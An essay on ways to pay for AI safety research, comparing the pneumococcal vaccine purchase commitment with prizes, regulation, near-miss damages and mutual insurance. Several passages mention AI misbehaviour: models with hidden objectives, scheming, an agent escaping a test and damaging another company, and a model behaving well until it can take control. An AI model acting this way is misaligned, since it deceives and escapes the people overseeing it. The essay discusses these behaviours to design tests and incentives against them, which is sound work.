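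In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) review the first trial of the idea, which they helped to design. The trial targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

1. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged \$1.5 billion.
2. In 2009 Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, invited companies to compete for ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than \$3.50 each.
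3. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million, or 15% of that, secured 15% of the fund, which is \$225 million.
4. The company received its \$225 million as an extra \$3.50 on each early dose. It therefore earned \$7.00 a dose for roughly the first 64 million doses, and at most \$3.50 for the other 236 million in its contract.

Each company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to make. If the donors had simply added \$3.50 to the price of every dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

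In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and they later promised more. By 2016 companies were supplying over 160 million doses a year, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine. Its price fell to \$2.90. In June 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply it at \$2.00, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

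Kremer and colleagues estimate that the pneumococcal vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but nobody knows how many of those people would have got it without the commitment. The best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

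That comparison probably overstates what the commitment achieved. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* concludes that the commitment was not solely responsible for the results, and mentions other help, including a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization before the commitment began.

### What the critics found

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objects that the donors chose a disease that already had a vaccine, on sale since 2000. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that other manufacturers had also started their research before the commitment, so it gave them little reason to invent anything. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. Supply still fell short between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without it.

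MSF also thinks the donors paid too much because they knew too little about manufacturing costs. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken a lower price. But they argue that overpaying did far less harm than the deaths that would have followed if the price had been too low to attract companies. They calculate that \$3.50 was a better offer than \$2.00 even if there was only a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, though the exact percentage depends on what else the donors could have bought.

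Gavi's final evaluation supports the criticism about research, because it found no evidence that the commitment sped up the development of new vaccines. It did find that the commitment led companies to pack several doses in a vial, which made each dose cheaper. The trial is therefore good evidence that a promise can get factories built for a nearly finished product, but very weak evidence that one can get a distant product invented.

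The American government's Covid-19 vaccine contracts come closer to rewarding invention. In 2020 the government promised Pfizer about \$2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked, and regulators authorised it that December. But companies already expected enormous demand, and they could build on decades of publicly funded research.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best contract depends heavily on how far the product has been developed. When a vaccine is nearly ready, the buyer can learn from published trials whether it works. When it is years away, the buyer has to specify a product that doesn't exist yet, and may end up owing money for one that meets the specification but that no country wants. Making countries pay part of the price guards against this.

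Political incentives favour commitments to pay for products that are nearly ready. A company with a product in late trials has good reason to lobby for such a commitment, and for technical requirements that exclude its rivals. A researcher with an early idea has much less to gain from lobbying, and a politician may leave office before a longer-term commitment produces anything.

### Whether a buyer could describe a safety technique

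Unlike an advance purchase, which pays for units of a product, a prize pays for a result. AI safety researchers have tried small prizes. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked for ways to make a model report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The judges tested each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail. The center received 197 proposals and gave out \$274,000, but nobody solved the problem. The prizes rewarded promising ideas, so they did not require a test of whether a finished technique works.

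Carbon removal, like a safety technique that averts harm to strangers, mostly benefits people who do not pay for it, so it needed buyers willing to fund it deliberately. In 2022, Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and other companies promised \$925 million for removing carbon dioxide from the air. They could pay by the tonne, but AI safety has no equivalent unit, so a large prize would need a test of whether a technique works.

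For interpretability, a buyer could extend Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden objective. An independent team would train 40 models, give 20 of them a hidden objective, and tell nobody which. A method would win if it identified at least 18 of the objectives and wrongly flagged no more than one of the other models. It would also have to add less than 5% to the cost of running a model, so that developers could afford to use it.

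The main weakness is that a planted aim may differ from one that develops by itself, in which case the buyer would be paying for methods based on a misleading test. The buyer could withhold half the money until several developers had used the method on their own models for a year. Like the countries' share of the vaccine price, this would help screen out useless products, since developers would reject a method that wasted their time, though they might also reject a good one that slowed them down.

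Other techniques are harder to specify. A test of scalable oversight needs questions with known answers, which means somebody could already check them. For provably safe design, a computer can check the proof, but people have to judge whether the theorem covers the real dangers.

Researchers also have to wait for prize money. At a discount rate of 15% a year, \$200 million in six years is worth about \$86 million today, so a team with a one-in-four chance of winning should spend no more than about \$22 million trying. Smaller payments for earlier steps would shorten the wait if the buyer could define the steps. A university group that cannot borrow against a possible prize would also need a grant. Kremer and colleagues intend purchase promises to supplement direct funding rather than replace it.

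### Rules that demand more than present methods can do

A legal requirement can make a technique valuable to a developer even if all the harm it prevents would fall on strangers. Suppose a regulator won't let a developer release a very capable model until the developer shows that the model has no hidden aims. If the model would earn \$500 million a month, a method that gets it approved six months sooner is worth \$3 billion to the developer. If the developer thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will enforce the rule, the method's expected value is still \$300 million.

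In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, although no car on sale could meet the limits. The carmakers won several delays, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. Suppliers had developed the parts while the carmakers were still arguing about the deadline.

A legislature could announce now what safety evidence it will require from AI developers once their models reach a certain level of ability. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fund the research years ahead. But they might expect the regulator to relax the rule rather than halt an industry, in which case lobbying would be a better investment than research.

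With catalytic converters, an engineer could also measure the exhaust to see whether a car passed, but safety techniques lack such a test. If nobody can measure an AI's hidden aims, a regulator must either accept whatever evidence developers can produce or require a particular method. Requiring a method would, as with the scrubber rules, leave developers little reason to look for a better one.

### Laws and promises in late 2026

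The measures in force or on the way by late 2026 mostly check what developers do with present systems.

| Measure | Main requirement | Reward for research on more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce large-scale risks | Some, because the duty applies to each new model |
| Illinois audit law | Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit | Little, unless the framework promises such research |
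| California's auditor registry | AI auditors go on a public list | None directly |
| White House accord | Signatories promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Little, but it has prompted some work on scheming |

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so if someone invents a better method, the Commission may be able to expect all of these developers to use it. This would reward whoever sells the method, but the Act does not require any developer to invent one.

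Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors check whether a company has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control. Auditors will therefore have little to check if a company's framework makes few commitments.

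Such an audit could still help research whose benefits appear only at high capability, if a developer had promised to fund it. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power failed partly because outsiders could not check it. If a similar promise had been in a framework covered by the Illinois law, an auditor could have asked for the figures each year. But because developers know this, the law may also discourage them from making generous promises.

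Illinois will require the audits from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they apply to developers with more than \$500 million in revenue the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois to act as a national standard because developers offer their models in all three states.

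California's registry can help people find out who audits AI systems, but listing more auditors does not improve any auditor's ability to detect a hidden aim in a system.

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. OpenAI tied Apollo Research's search for scheming to the accord, and few customers would have paid for that search. This is the best sign so far that the accord can draw money towards work on failures that have not yet hurt anyone, but it has no legal force, so OpenAI can stop at any time.

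### Damages after a near miss

A developer pays ordinary damages only after the harm, and it cannot pay more than it owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that if a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one, courts should add the expected cost of the larger harm to the damages.

If an agent escaped a test and did \$10 million of damage to another company, and one such escape in 100 would lead to a \$100 billion harm, the court would add \$1 billion to the damages. A technique that prevented escapes would then start saving the developer money years before any catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of case Weil had in mind.

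American courts would probably not award such a sum under current law. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they would be 100 times as large. Each side's experts would also disagree completely about the one-in-100 figure, because nobody has records of similar escapes that ended in disaster.

Charging for near misses is also limited by what a company can pay. If a near miss had a 1% chance of becoming a disaster that cost \$10 trillion, the expected cost is \$100 billion, which would bankrupt most developers. And some of the worst failures may have no near miss, because a model that behaves well until it can take control causes no earlier incident for a court to judge.

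The standard of liability also affects safety research. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it took too little care, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that courts in practice compare its conduct with industry norms. A developer that matches its rivals can therefore escape liability without funding anything new. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was, so any technique that prevents the harm saves it money.

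### Insurance

Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly cost. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of a claim for \$2 billion, the insurer must charge at least \$20 million a year to cover it. A technique that halves the chance could cut the premium by \$10 million from the first year, so the developer would in effect earn an intermediate return on the technique even if no accident ever happens.

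Premiums fall only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen, and the saving reflects only the part of the harm that the policy covers. A \$2 billion policy, for example, covers 2% of a \$100 billion harm.

Insurers sometimes fund safety research, as American car insurers did with crash tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains when this is likely. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not pay for the study.

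Competition discourages insurers from investing in safety, because an insurer that makes its customers safer may lose them to a rival that can now offer them a cheaper policy. A single insurer for the whole industry keeps the benefit, and studies of housing insurance in Switzerland suggest that monopoly insurers do invest more in preventing losses. A legal duty to insure is also needed, so that customers can't drop their cover once they become safer. Large policies help because insurers give far more attention to those above about \$100 million. Strict liability also helps, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping a customer argue that it was careful enough.

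A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so it has a particularly clear reason to prevent losses. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants and a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members. The inspections now affect premiums. Trout regards the industry as an unusually successful case of companies policing one another. But the operators already had commercial insurance before the accident, and regulators could close a dangerous plant, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety came from insurance.

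By default, AI developers will not be able to buy the insurance that would matter most. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cover above about \$500 million would probably be unavailable. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry at least \$2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and forbid them to use insurance companies they own to meet the requirement. Governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not.

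A broader law with a low minimum would achieve much less. If it required thousands of companies to carry \$100 million of insurance each and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes, sell policies for everyday errors and learn which customers were risky only after claims came in.

A well-designed mutual might fund a useful amount of research. If five developers each paid a yearly premium of 8% for \$2 billion of cover, and the mutual spent 5% of its premiums on research, that would come to \$40 million a year. Trout expects the money to go to ways of controlling untrustworthy agents, tests for dangerous abilities, and possibly interpretability. He does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to the products their policyholders already sell, so provably safe design would still need grants.

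### How soon each payer could act

Grants are the quickest of these arrangements. The UK's Alignment Project chose its first projects within about seven months of opening. The pneumococcal commitment took five years to go from a detailed proposal in 2005 to its first contracts, even though companies had nearly finished the vaccines. The Illinois audits start eighteen months after the governor signed the law. A lawsuit over a near miss could last for years, and no government requires the insurance Trout recommends.

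If very capable systems are two or three years away, only grants and developers' own budgets can pay for research that has to begin now. The premise that nobody besides developers will pay in time looks right about most of the alternatives but wrong about grants, which arrive in time but are small. Purchase promises and strict rules could still affect spending before they take effect, because a developer that expects a future payment or penalty has a reason to prepare for it.

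Most of the slower arrangements depend on measuring whether a technique works. A prize committee needs a test to choose a winner, a regulator needs one to approve a release, and an insurer needs one to lower a premium. A grant-maker could pay for those tests now. Training forty modest-sized models, some with hidden aims and some without, might cost a few million dollars. The prize committee, the regulator and the insurer could all use the same set, as long as nobody revealed which models had hidden aims.
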